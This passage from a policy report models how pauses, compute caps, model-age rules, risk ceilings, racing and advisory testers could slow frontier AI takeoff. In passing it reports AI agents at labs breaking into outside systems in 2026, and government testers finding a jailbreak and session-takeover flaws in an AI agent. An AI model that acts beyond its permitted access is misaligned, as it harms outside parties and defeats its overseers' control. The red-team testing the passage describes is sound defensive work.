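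The delays come from applying the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than it would on trend. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and the dates depend on a trend that ended in 2025, so the lengths of the delays are more informative than the dates.

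The slowdown in that scenario is commercial, but a government quota on chips could be modelled with the same equations. The hard part is choosing the baseline, which is how fast compute would grow without the quota. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, because the lab must move from renting chips to building data centres and eventually to waiting for new chip factories. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 on the earlier trend would arrive around 2035. If growth was going to slow anyway, a quota causes delay only to the extent that it pushes compute below that slower path.

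The most important assumption is that experimental compute is the only thing limiting progress in algorithms. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model is accurate only until such a loop starts. They also tried adding human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This version doesn't test the feedback loop, because human researchers can't be copied the way a model can.

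The assumption of steady growth is also weaker now, because Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen faster since April 2024. If compute growth didn't speed up to match, something else contributed, such as reinforcement learning.

### Four options for pacing a lab

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, is about the period when AI does much of the research. It proposes four rules that the US government could impose on American labs, starting with the simplest. Its authors spent less than a week on the proposals and call them tentative.

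| Rule | What the lab must do | What an auditor must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, including internal ones, for example by using all compute to serve customers | That no compute trains or improves a model |
| Compute floors | Use at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How the lab divides its compute, whether the customers are genuine, and whether the lab publishes the safety work |
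| Model-age rule | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Which model each task uses, and whether the task counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the estimated chance of catastrophe below a limit, such as 1% per company per month | The risk itself, judged from inside the company |

A pause is the easiest rule to check, and the AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose one today with almost no preparation. A little progress would still continue, since a lab could generate training data for later use and keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

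The compute floors need closer inspection because a lab might sell computing time to a friendly company, which would use the lab's model to generate training data and send it back. To prevent this, labs would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations. Auditors would need roughly the access of a privileged employee to confirm compliance.

Safety research is harder to police because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes making labs publish it. A lab that did capability research on chips set aside for safety would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, labs would also keep their best code out of the safety experiments, which could make the results less useful. The project proposes starting with a floor of about 5%, settling the publication rules, and then raising the floor.

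Under the model-age rule, an auditor has to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it is helping with AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety work would be sensible, but labs could exploit them. As an unusual side effect of the rule, the public could use a new model for months before the lab's own researchers could.

The risk ceiling comes closest to what the AI Futures Project wants, but it is the hardest to enforce. Several independent assessors would each estimate a company's risk, and the government would combine the estimates. Nobody can verify these estimates the way an auditor can verify a compute share. Labs would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

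The AI Futures Project simulated the floors and the model-age rule from the Automated Coder onwards. The floors slow progress more early in takeoff, at low capability levels, and the model-age rule slows it more late in takeoff, at high levels. An explicit equation for research speed shows why.

### An equation for research speed

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has put all four options into one model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures capability *F* on a scale that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of takeoff. The speed of progress along this scale is

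speed = φ(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)^ε

*K* is the lab's total compute and *x* is the share that goes to capability research, so *x* × *K* is the compute available for that research. The exponent ε, called the elasticity, determines how strongly speed responds to that compute. With ε = 1/2, a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. φ(*F*) is the productivity of the AI model that helps with the research, and Gan assumes that it rises tenfold during takeoff. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this feedback loop.

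The two models differ most on a freeze on chips. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress would fade towards zero if compute stopped growing. In Gan's equation, a fixed stock of chips keeps producing progress because each better model makes those chips more productive. With Gan's baseline numbers, an 18-month takeoff would last about 32 months if compute stopped growing at the start, and about 22.5 months if it grew half as fast. Gan does not report these two figures, which are calculated from the equation. A chip quota might therefore cause years of delay before AI automates research, but only months of delay afterwards.

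In Gan's baseline, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. A lab that starts takeoff a year late can therefore match the research compute it would have had at each stage of an on-time takeoff with a quarter of its usual share, or 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. Gan calls this the replay identity. In general, a lab that starts τ months late and gives research 50% × 2^(−τ/6) of its compute will pass every milestone exactly τ months late. The rest of its compute is free for customers or safety research.

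Gan says repeatedly that these inputs are judgements, not estimates. The 18-month takeoff comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which describes it as highly uncertain. Gan chose the elasticity, the growth of compute, the tenfold gain in productivity and the 50% research share. For comparison, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites company documents showing that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Gan considers this a fast case, and the growth has not yet shown the slowdown that Epoch AI expected. Paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of that spending, so research may take well over half of a real lab's compute.

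The papers are preprints, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra. The formulas for delay are short enough to check by hand.

### A worked example

The results below are calculated from the equation using Gan's baseline, which has an elasticity of 1/2, compute that doubles every six months, a full-speed takeoff of 18 months and a research share of 50%. Gan's own figures are included where they provide a check.

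With an elasticity of 1/2, research capacity doubles every 12 months, so the research a lab has accumulated by month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. At full speed, the lab reaches takeoff in month 18, after accumulating 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83, units. The delay caused by a pause or a cap on research is the extra time the lab takes to reach 1.83 units. The productivity term φ does not affect the delay because it depends only on capability, and the lab passes through the same capability levels in the same order with or without the restriction.

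With a 12-month pause at the start, the lab accumulates nothing until month 12 and then returns to its usual 50% share. By month *T* it has 2^(*T*/12) − 2 units. Setting this equal to 1.83 gives *T* = 23.2 months, so takeoff ends 5.2 months late, as Gan also reports.

A cap on research at 10% of compute leaves the lab with a fifth of its usual research compute, so it works at √(1/5), or about 45%, of its usual speed for a given amount of total compute. It therefore needs 1.83 ÷ √(1/5), or about 4.09, units on the full-speed scale. It reaches them in month 28.2, 10.2 months late.

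With a cap at 5%, speed falls to √(1/10), or 32%, and the requirement rises to 5.78 units. Takeoff ends in month 33.1, a delay of 15.1 months.

The same method gives a delay of 4.1 months for a cap at 25% and 12 months for a cap at 7.7%, both of which match Gan's results. The caps at 5% and 10% also correspond to the AI Futures Project's compute floors, which together leave 5% of compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which makes the effective share about 10%. The floors therefore delay takeoff by ten months if safety research has these spillovers and by fifteen if it doesn't.

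Under the model-age rule, φ depends on the model the lab had nine months earlier. Solving the equation in stages to account for this gives a delay of about 7.6 months.

The length of takeoff is one of the least certain inputs. According to Gan, the AI Futures Model's published forecasts of this length have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The table shows the delay to the end of takeoff, in months, for three possible lengths of takeoff at full speed, with all other inputs at their baseline values.

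| Rule | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start | 8.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Cap on research at 25% of compute | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Cap on research at 10% of compute | 7.0 | 10.2 | 12.7 |
| Cap on research at 5% of compute | 10.9 | 15.1 | 18.4 |

A pause delays progress most if takeoff is fast, while a lasting cap delays it most if takeoff is slow. In a 36-month takeoff, compute grows 64-fold, so the research a paused lab misses in the first year is a tiny part of the total, whereas a cap restricts research throughout. No regulator knows how long takeoff will last, so a cap would give a more predictable delay.

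Other inputs also change the delay, but by less. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the pause would delay an 18-month takeoff by only 2.8 months, and the 10% cap would delay it by 13 months. If a lab normally gave 70% of its compute to research, the 10% cap would be a deeper cut and would cause a 12.5-month delay.

### Early and late delay

The equation also explains the pattern in the AI Futures Project's simulations. In Gan's baseline, a lab at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only 2.9 months to cover the second half. Under the 10% cap, it reaches halfway 9.4 months late and the end 10.2 months late, so nearly all the delay falls in the first half. The second half still takes only 3.7 months because by then the lab's total compute has grown so much that even a tenth of it is a lot.

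The nine-month model-age rule, by contrast, has more effect later in takeoff. Early on, models improve slowly, so a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as the newest one. Later they improve fast, and a model that old is far behind. In the same calculation, the rule lengthens the second half of the scale from 2.9 months to about 6, although it causes less total delay than the 10% cap.

The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late, when AI systems are more dangerous but can also do more of the safety research. It adds that the model-age rule has a larger effect if takeoff is fast. Gan's equation supports this, since with a nine-month takeoff the rule still causes a delay of about 7.5 months, which nearly doubles the length of takeoff. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up its own development can therefore accept the rule, expecting it to cause little delay.

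### Stored-up compute

Surprisingly, a complete halt of a year causes a delay of only 5.2 months in the example, half the delay caused by a 10% cap, because chips keep arriving during the pause. When the lab resumes, having skipped the least productive year of takeoff, it has four times as much compute as when it stopped and does research twice as fast as it could have a year earlier.

The delay therefore depends on when it is measured. Just after the pause, the lab is 12 months behind where it would have been, but by the end of takeoff it has made up almost seven of those months. If the same pause started in month 15, takeoff would end about 10.6 months late, because the lab would have little time left to catch up. But the lab would also be holding a far more capable model during the pause. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause that starts after about month 13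 raises the chance of catastrophe, while an earlier one lowers it.

A regulator could prevent the catch-up by also limiting research after the pause. If the lab resumed research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, the replay identity implies that every milestone would arrive exactly a year late. The limit after the pause would account for more than half of that delay. It would also be easier for the lab to accept, since the lab would have far more compute for customers than before.

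All this assumes that the rule doesn't change how fast compute grows, which is reasonable for a pause of about a year. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, according to a company filing that Gan cites, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre usually takes one to two years to build. So most of the chips due to arrive during a 12-month pause would already be on order. If a lab used all its compute to serve customers during the pause, as the AI Futures Project suggests, it would also have revenue to pay for those chips.

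The delay from a longer pause is harder to predict. Investors might stop funding new data centres for a company that couldn't build new models, so less compute would accumulate and the delay would grow. But a lab that expected the pause to end might buy extra chips so it could move faster afterwards. Gan notes that a lab under a cap on its research share could also buy more chips, because a smaller share of a larger total may come to as many chips as before. To be sure of the delay, a regulator would therefore need to limit total compute as well as the research share.

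Researchers at the paused lab can also spend the year planning experiments while the chips serve customers. Gan's equation omits this work because it has no term for human ideas. In practice, the planning would probably shorten the delay further.

Stored-up compute is a greater concern for international agreements, which could last much longer. The AI Futures Project warns that unused chips could lead to a very fast takeoff if such an agreement collapsed, and its scenario AI 2040 includes a mutual threat to destroy compute for this reason. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a rival six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up at the start of an agreement, but less than six months once the agreement had lasted two years.

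### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

The delay from a risk ceiling depends on how quickly safety research makes models less dangerous, because a lab may go as fast as it likes while its estimated risk stays under the limit. Gan calls this rate the central unknown, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk. He infers a baseline value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a good ceiling could lower the chance of catastrophe in a takeoff from 75% at full speed to 40%.

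Gan then sets the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, which delays takeoff by exactly a year when safety research is as productive as in the baseline. The same ceiling causes a delay of 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

The AI Futures Project also wants a limit on delay. It puts the acceptable maximum at about a year, its estimate of how long China would take to catch up if American labs stopped. The ceiling and the deadline can conflict:

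- Without any safety work, the final model of the takeoff would carry about 57 times the monthly risk that the ceiling allows. Safety research has to halve that risk nearly six times.
- At the baseline productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab uses all its compute for safety. The lab therefore needs at least 17 months.
- Takeoff may last 30 months at most, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. The lab has enough time at the baseline.
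- If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the baseline, the minimum exceeds 30 months. No rule of any kind can then keep both promises.

Gan also looks for a policy that does keep both. The lab uses all its compute for safety research for the first 12 months, then replays the normal path with 12.5% of its compute for capabilities and the rest for safety. This works as long as productivity is at least 0.69 times the baseline. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a lab surviving that without public money.

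A monthly limit also permits more total risk the longer takeoff lasts. If three companies each operate at the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe is about 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30. These figures are calculated from the limit alone, and the real risk would be lower if companies stayed well below it for part of the time.

A legislator who wants a predictable delay should therefore prefer a rule on compute shares, because its dates don't depend on safety research, although the risk remains uncertain. A ceiling makes the risk predictable but leaves the delay uncertain, and its critics could reasonably say that a law with a possible delay of anywhere from one year to more than four is hard to vote for.

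### Release rules and advisory bodies in the equations

The equation for research speed includes the lab's compute, the share used for research, the quality of the model that helps with the research and the elasticity, but not whether the public can use the lab's latest model. An order that takes a finished model off the market therefore has no direct effect on when the lab reaches the next capability level, however long the release delay, and neither does an advisory body that tests a model and publishes a report. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues also leave out releases and reports, and progress in them depends on training compute, experimental compute and algorithms. The AI Futures Project mentions public deployment as something a government could target, but none of its four options targets it.

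A release order or a report can still affect progress indirectly by changing one of the terms. The following figures again come from arithmetic on Gan's baseline, assuming each change lasts throughout takeoff.

If a release ban left half of the lab's customer chips idle and the lab moved them to research, the research share *x* would rise from 50% to 72.5% and takeoff would end two months sooner. If a critical report from an advisory body persuaded the lab to move five percentage points of its compute from research to safety, the share would fall and takeoff would end about 0.6 months later. A voluntary shift would have to be much larger to match even a fairly mild binding cap.

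Total compute *K* could grow more slowly if the lab lost revenue or investors. If *K* doubled every nine months instead of every six, takeoff would end 2.7 months later, but a ban on one model for a few weeks is unlikely to have that large an effect.

The productivity term φ changes only if the order also covers internal use. A ban that stops a lab's researchers from using the newest model works like a model-age rule while it lasts. Of the three terms, φ is the one a government could change most directly by rewording a release order, since it would only have to add the company's own staff to those barred from using the model.

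## Models in which incidents and rivals change the speed of development

The models in the previous section take a rule as given and calculate how much delay it causes. In practice, an accident can make a strict rule politically possible, and fear of a competitor can prevent one. Other models therefore let the speed of development change in response to accidents and competitors.

### Incidents as a brake

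When labs move faster, they have less time to test each model, and more goes wrong. A serious incident may lead the lab to pause, the public to demand action and the government to write rules. Development then slows, incidents become rarer and the pressure eases. This is negative feedback, which is also how a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature. The first steps of this loop were visible in 2026, when labs paused some of their work after their own AI agents broke into outside systems.

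An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose labs have one serious incident for every four months' worth of progress at today's pace, and each incident stops development for two months. Four months' worth of progress then takes six months. Now suppose AI makes research ten times as fast. The labs do the same work in 0.4 months and then stop for two, so they advance at about 1.7 times today's pace instead of ten times. However fast research becomes, they can't exceed twice today's pace. (Stored-up compute would weaken the brake somewhat.)

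Nobody knows how strong the real brake is. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that accelerating growth in finite systems normally runs into frictions and ends up following an S-shaped curve. They say it is unknown at what point frictions would slow AI that automates its own research, and they recommend measuring possible frictions over time. A political reaction to incidents would be one such friction, though an unusual one, because people decide how strong it is.

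The loop works only if people notice incidents. If outsiders learn of only one incident in four, the labs in the example advance at about 4.4 times today's pace. The AI Futures Project wants companies to share details of incidents such as the Hugging Face hack of 2026, voluntarily or under a government mandate. An advisory body could collect and publish such reports.

To slow development, incidents must also hold the lab up for long enough. If a lab can fix each fault in a week and carry on, the pace in the example rises to about six times today's. A binding rule has an advantage here because it can keep development paused until someone outside the lab is satisfied with the repair.

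Timing may be the worst problem. In Li Gan's model of takeoff, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month period, so the most alarming incidents might come when there is almost no time left to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human institutions do not speed up along with technology. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead and held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. A 15-day notice period would take up a sixth of the last three months in Gan's model.

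Finally, an incident can instead speed up development if a government blames a rival. An attack by another country's AI may persuade officials that their own labs are too slow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse. Faster development then makes another incident more likely.

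### Learning about harm

People also learn from incidents how dangerous a technology is. Several economists have modeled how fast society should adopt a new technology while still learning about its harms. Their models describe what a sensible regulator would do rather than what governments will do, but they help show when a slowdown does more good than harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can adopt a technology that raises productivity but may prove harmful. The best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage. Firms that don't bear all the damage choose the wrong pace. A uniform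 rule for all sectors helps but generally isn't enough to correct this.

Their case for going slowly depends on how society learns about harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, classify the model as learning by waiting, in which time reveals the harms even if few people use the technology. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes learning by doing, in which only real use reveals them. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because harms then come to light sooner and regulators can react.

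An example with made-up numbers shows why the assumption matters. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If it is safe, it brings $10 billion a year in benefits, and if it is unsafe, adopting it does $100 billion of permanent damage. If a year of study would show whether it is safe, waiting costs an expected $8 billion in benefits but avoids an expected $20 billion in damage. If only use can show this, waiting still costs $8 billion and provides no information. Trying the technology in 5% of the market would be better, with expected damage of $1 billion.

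Gans's argument is persuasive for ordinary harms that people can observe and correct, such as bad medical advice or fraud. It fails if the first harm is a catastrophe. It also supports using existing models, not rushing to build stronger ones, so a government could follow it by allowing releases while limiting research. A long release delay would slow learning about ordinary harms without slowing the labs much.

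Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must try it in a sandbox, a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator approves or withdraws the algorithm based on the results. In their model, taxing developers for the expected harm does not achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

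Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by waiting with learning by doing in a model where a firm raises its technology level over time and can never lower it. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. The regulator caps the level the firm may reach in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. The firm is keener on the technology than society is, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, society benefits from that caution too. The firm probably has discouraging information or wants to see what the next period brings. They also prove, for a finite number of technology levels, that no other rule with the same guarantee would survive if the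 regulator could change its mind later. For example, a tax on progress below the cap would make the firm stop too early, and the regulator would then want to remove the tax.

The delay under such a rule depends on the news that arrives. Good news could raise the cap so quickly that it barely constrains the firm, and bad news could keep it at the same level indefinitely. An advisory body could supply the news, but the proof requires a cap that the firm cannot exceed. The proof also assumes a single firm, so no rival can overtake it while it obeys the cap.

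### Labs in a race

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to have. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why such an agreement should be so hard when both men would prefer to slow down.

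In an early model, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, AI developers in a race each choose how much safety to give up for speed. A large reward for finishing first weakens the incentive to be careful. But each developer chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Only further development is dangerous. At first, the extra profit outweighs the danger. Later, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too.

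If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where going further would not benefit a firm even if its rival had stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will also stop. If firms detect a stop too slowly, both may keep racing indefinitely, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other would keep racing regardless. Faster detection doesn't always help, because with moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

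Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and restart. They also add a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capabilities are above the threshold. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capabilities. Keeping to the threshold would then lower annual profit growth by about five percentage points. By the model's formula, both firms do better if they keep to the threshold together whenever racing carries an annual risk of disaster above about 5%.

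The firms may race anyway. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, and much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Racing breaks down only when the risk is high, because a firm that found itself ahead would then prefer to pause. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a cheating firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

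An advisory body could have more effect in a race than in models of a single lab. If it could inspect internal models and report its findings quickly, each lab would have less reason to fear that a rival was secretly advancing. This might be enough to slow development when the labs would like to slow down together. But if the profit outweighs the risk to the labs themselves, better information won't change their behaviour, even if the risk to everyone else is large.

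### One lab's pause and a rule for all

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much difference it makes to bind every lab. He puts three equal labs into his model of takeoff, and each chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

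Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. For a lab in the race, the month must lower the total hazard (roughly, the chance of catastrophe added up over takeoff) by 8.3 percentage points. If one common rule binds all three, 0.25 points is enough. Only discounting, the preference for earlier profits, then counts against delay. The racing figure has three parts:

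- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points.
- Another 0.5 points arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.
- The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize, in which any month a lab gives up improves its rivals' chances.

In the model, takeoff lasts 18 months when all three labs race. If they all follow the rule that maximises their joint expected profits, it lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. Under that rule, the labs use only 0.06% of their compute for capability research.

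If one lab adopts the same limit alone, the other two labs in Gan's model reduce their research share from 50% to 35% because they face less competition. But they still finish takeoff in about 20 months, so the limit delays capabilities by about two months, compared with 51 months if it bound every lab. The table compares this case with two milder limits. The delays are calculated from Gan's formula for the length of takeoff, and the chances of catastrophe are Gan's figures.

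| Limit on research, as a share of compute | Delay if one lab adopts it | Delay if it binds all three | Chance of catastrophe, one lab | Chance of catastrophe, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 2 months | 51 months | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.7 months | 15 months | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.5 months | 10 months | 68% | 52% |

The rivals only need to keep going at the same pace to fill the gap, as in Veld's scenario. In versions of the model with a smaller prize, rivals speed up in response to mild restraint. A joint promise without enforcement doesn't hold either, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

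To slow development, a binding rule must also restrict the right thing. Gan finds that if a law made every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety but did not limit research, the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75% by taking compute away from customers. By his formula, takeoff would end about two months sooner, although the chance of catastrophe would still fall to 54%. Real labs would probably not go that far because they need revenue, which the model leaves out.

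Takeoff would also be faster with more labs, taking about 28 months with two and less than 15 with four or five. Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead. This supports the research transparency in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, but in practice labs publish with a delay, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

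The 69 months depend on Gan's assumptions, so they should not be read as a forecast. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research, and he took the 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the best common rule allows a research share of 0.72%, which gives a takeoff of about 48 months. If the chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes labs settle at the 50% share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for catastrophe, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. The contrast between one lab and all labs is more believable than the exact length of either delay.

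### China

A US law would bind American labs but not Chinese ones, so opponents of a slowdown argue that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months, but it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after a US halt. The estimate is longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America, and Chinese labs would have less to copy or steal if US labs slowed down.

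Together, these estimates imply that Chinese labs would advance at a third to two-thirds of the current US pace if they had no new American work to draw on. If the US led by six months and China moved at half the current US pace, China would catch up a year after a US halt. If US labs instead slowed to half speed, China wouldn't catch up. But if China could match the current US pace without copying, it would catch up in six months after a US halt, or in twelve after a slowdown to half speed. This arithmetic assumes steady speeds, which would not hold in a takeoff.

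The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of China's progress is its own. The AI Futures Project gives its estimate without a detailed calculation, and the estimate could easily be too high. Chinese labs could still copy the models that US companies have already released, and with fewer new ones to imitate, they could put more effort into original research. An early slowdown also uses up part of the lead before the most dangerous period, when extra time would be worth more.

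The AI Futures Project acknowledges this last problem, but replies that American labs are far from secure against foreign governments. If they race to superhuman AI now, China could steal it almost immediately, and the lead would give them little advantage. Labs that slowed their research while rapidly improving security might end up further ahead at the levels of capability that matter. This answer is reasonable only if the same rule or some other pressure makes the labs improve their security. The US could also speed up again if China came close to overtaking it, and stored-up compute would help it do so.

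China's catch-up time therefore limits how long American regulation alone can delay AI progress. Gan applies this limit to every capability level, since a rival could overtake at any of them. A longer delay requires China to slow down too, through its own regulation or an agreement.

### A closing window

Governments may not always be able to enforce such an agreement. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Barnett considers a system that, like Plan A, relies on monitored data centres. States ban training above a compute threshold and move all AI chips except those in small clusters into these centres. This is feasible today because most of the chips, and the factories that make them, are still in a few places.

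As companies, smugglers and governments spread chips more widely, inspectors have more places to search. Even if most chips remain easy to find, inspections fail if the hidden ones are enough for one large training run. Each country must also convince its rivals that it has no secret stock, which is especially difficult if some chips are at military sites. Barnett thinks widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

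Better algorithms make the problem worse. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in 1.7 to 6.3 years. This wide range makes it hard to judge how urgent the problem is. Slowing the leading labs would presumably lengthen the time, since they produce many of the improvements, but Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research.

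Control becomes much harder once a lab has trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the finished model. The leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. No government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett says some losses can be reversed, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections, but he considers it almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model. This is a problem for a government that waits for a serious incident before it acts. In the economists' models, a regulator that waits holds the technology back while the regulator learns, but a government that postpones a decision lets chips and algorithms keep spreading. Barnett recommends acting early because governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach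 it.

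## Bodies that can test and comment but not compel

A government that wants to act before it has a law to enforce usually starts by setting up an institute to test models or asking the labs for promises. People disagree about whether this slows the labs at all.

Sceptics argue that advisory bodies don't slow AI labs, because a lab is free to ignore their advice. Others think the advice slows labs indirectly. Testers may find a fault that the company would rather fix before its customers notice. A published report can damage a lab's reputation and make large customers wait. If the model later causes harm, a written warning that the lab ignored will help anyone who sues. Labs may also hold back because they expect lawmakers to impose harsher rules if they don't.

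Planned release dates would be the best evidence of delay. If a lab planned to release a model on 1 March, received a critical finding in late February and released the model on 15 March, the finding probably delayed the release by two weeks. Labs seldom publish their plans, so outsiders usually see only the final date.

Comparing labs could also help show whether testing delays releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US testing centre since the Biden administration, whereas Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements with it in May 2026. If testing causes delay, the time between finishing a model and releasing it should have grown at those three companies after May. Showing that testing delays capabilities would take different evidence, such as a lab moving compute away from its next model or ceasing to use a model internally because of a report.

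### The American and British testers

The US centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

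CAISI works through voluntary agreements with labs. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and labs often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST hopes the agreements will lead to "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no power to demand more. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the labs is legally required to listen to it.

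The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no direct regulatory powers either, but it is much larger than CAISI. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million this year, including a loan, and AISI's at almost six times that. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), leaves out the loan and puts the ratio at eight to one. Both comparisons imply that AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year. In May the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called AISI the only government agency that Anthropic had trusted with Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, according to The Week's *AI*.

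Labs describe a new model's tests and risks in a document called a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer.

CAISI had been more visible a year earlier. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI had sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote the same month that government testers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, and that the company had restructured its defences as a result.

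Testers without legal power have therefore led companies to change their products. But no release date is known to have moved because of a finding by either institute, and a repair that takes a day could hardly cause a long delay. The repairs were to the protections around a model, so researchers could keep working on the next one.

Advice could matter more if it reached officials who can compel. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline in June, but that its results had little influence on the decision. That depended more on a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former AI czar David Sacks. AISI appears to have more influence over its own government. It works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises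 the prime minister.

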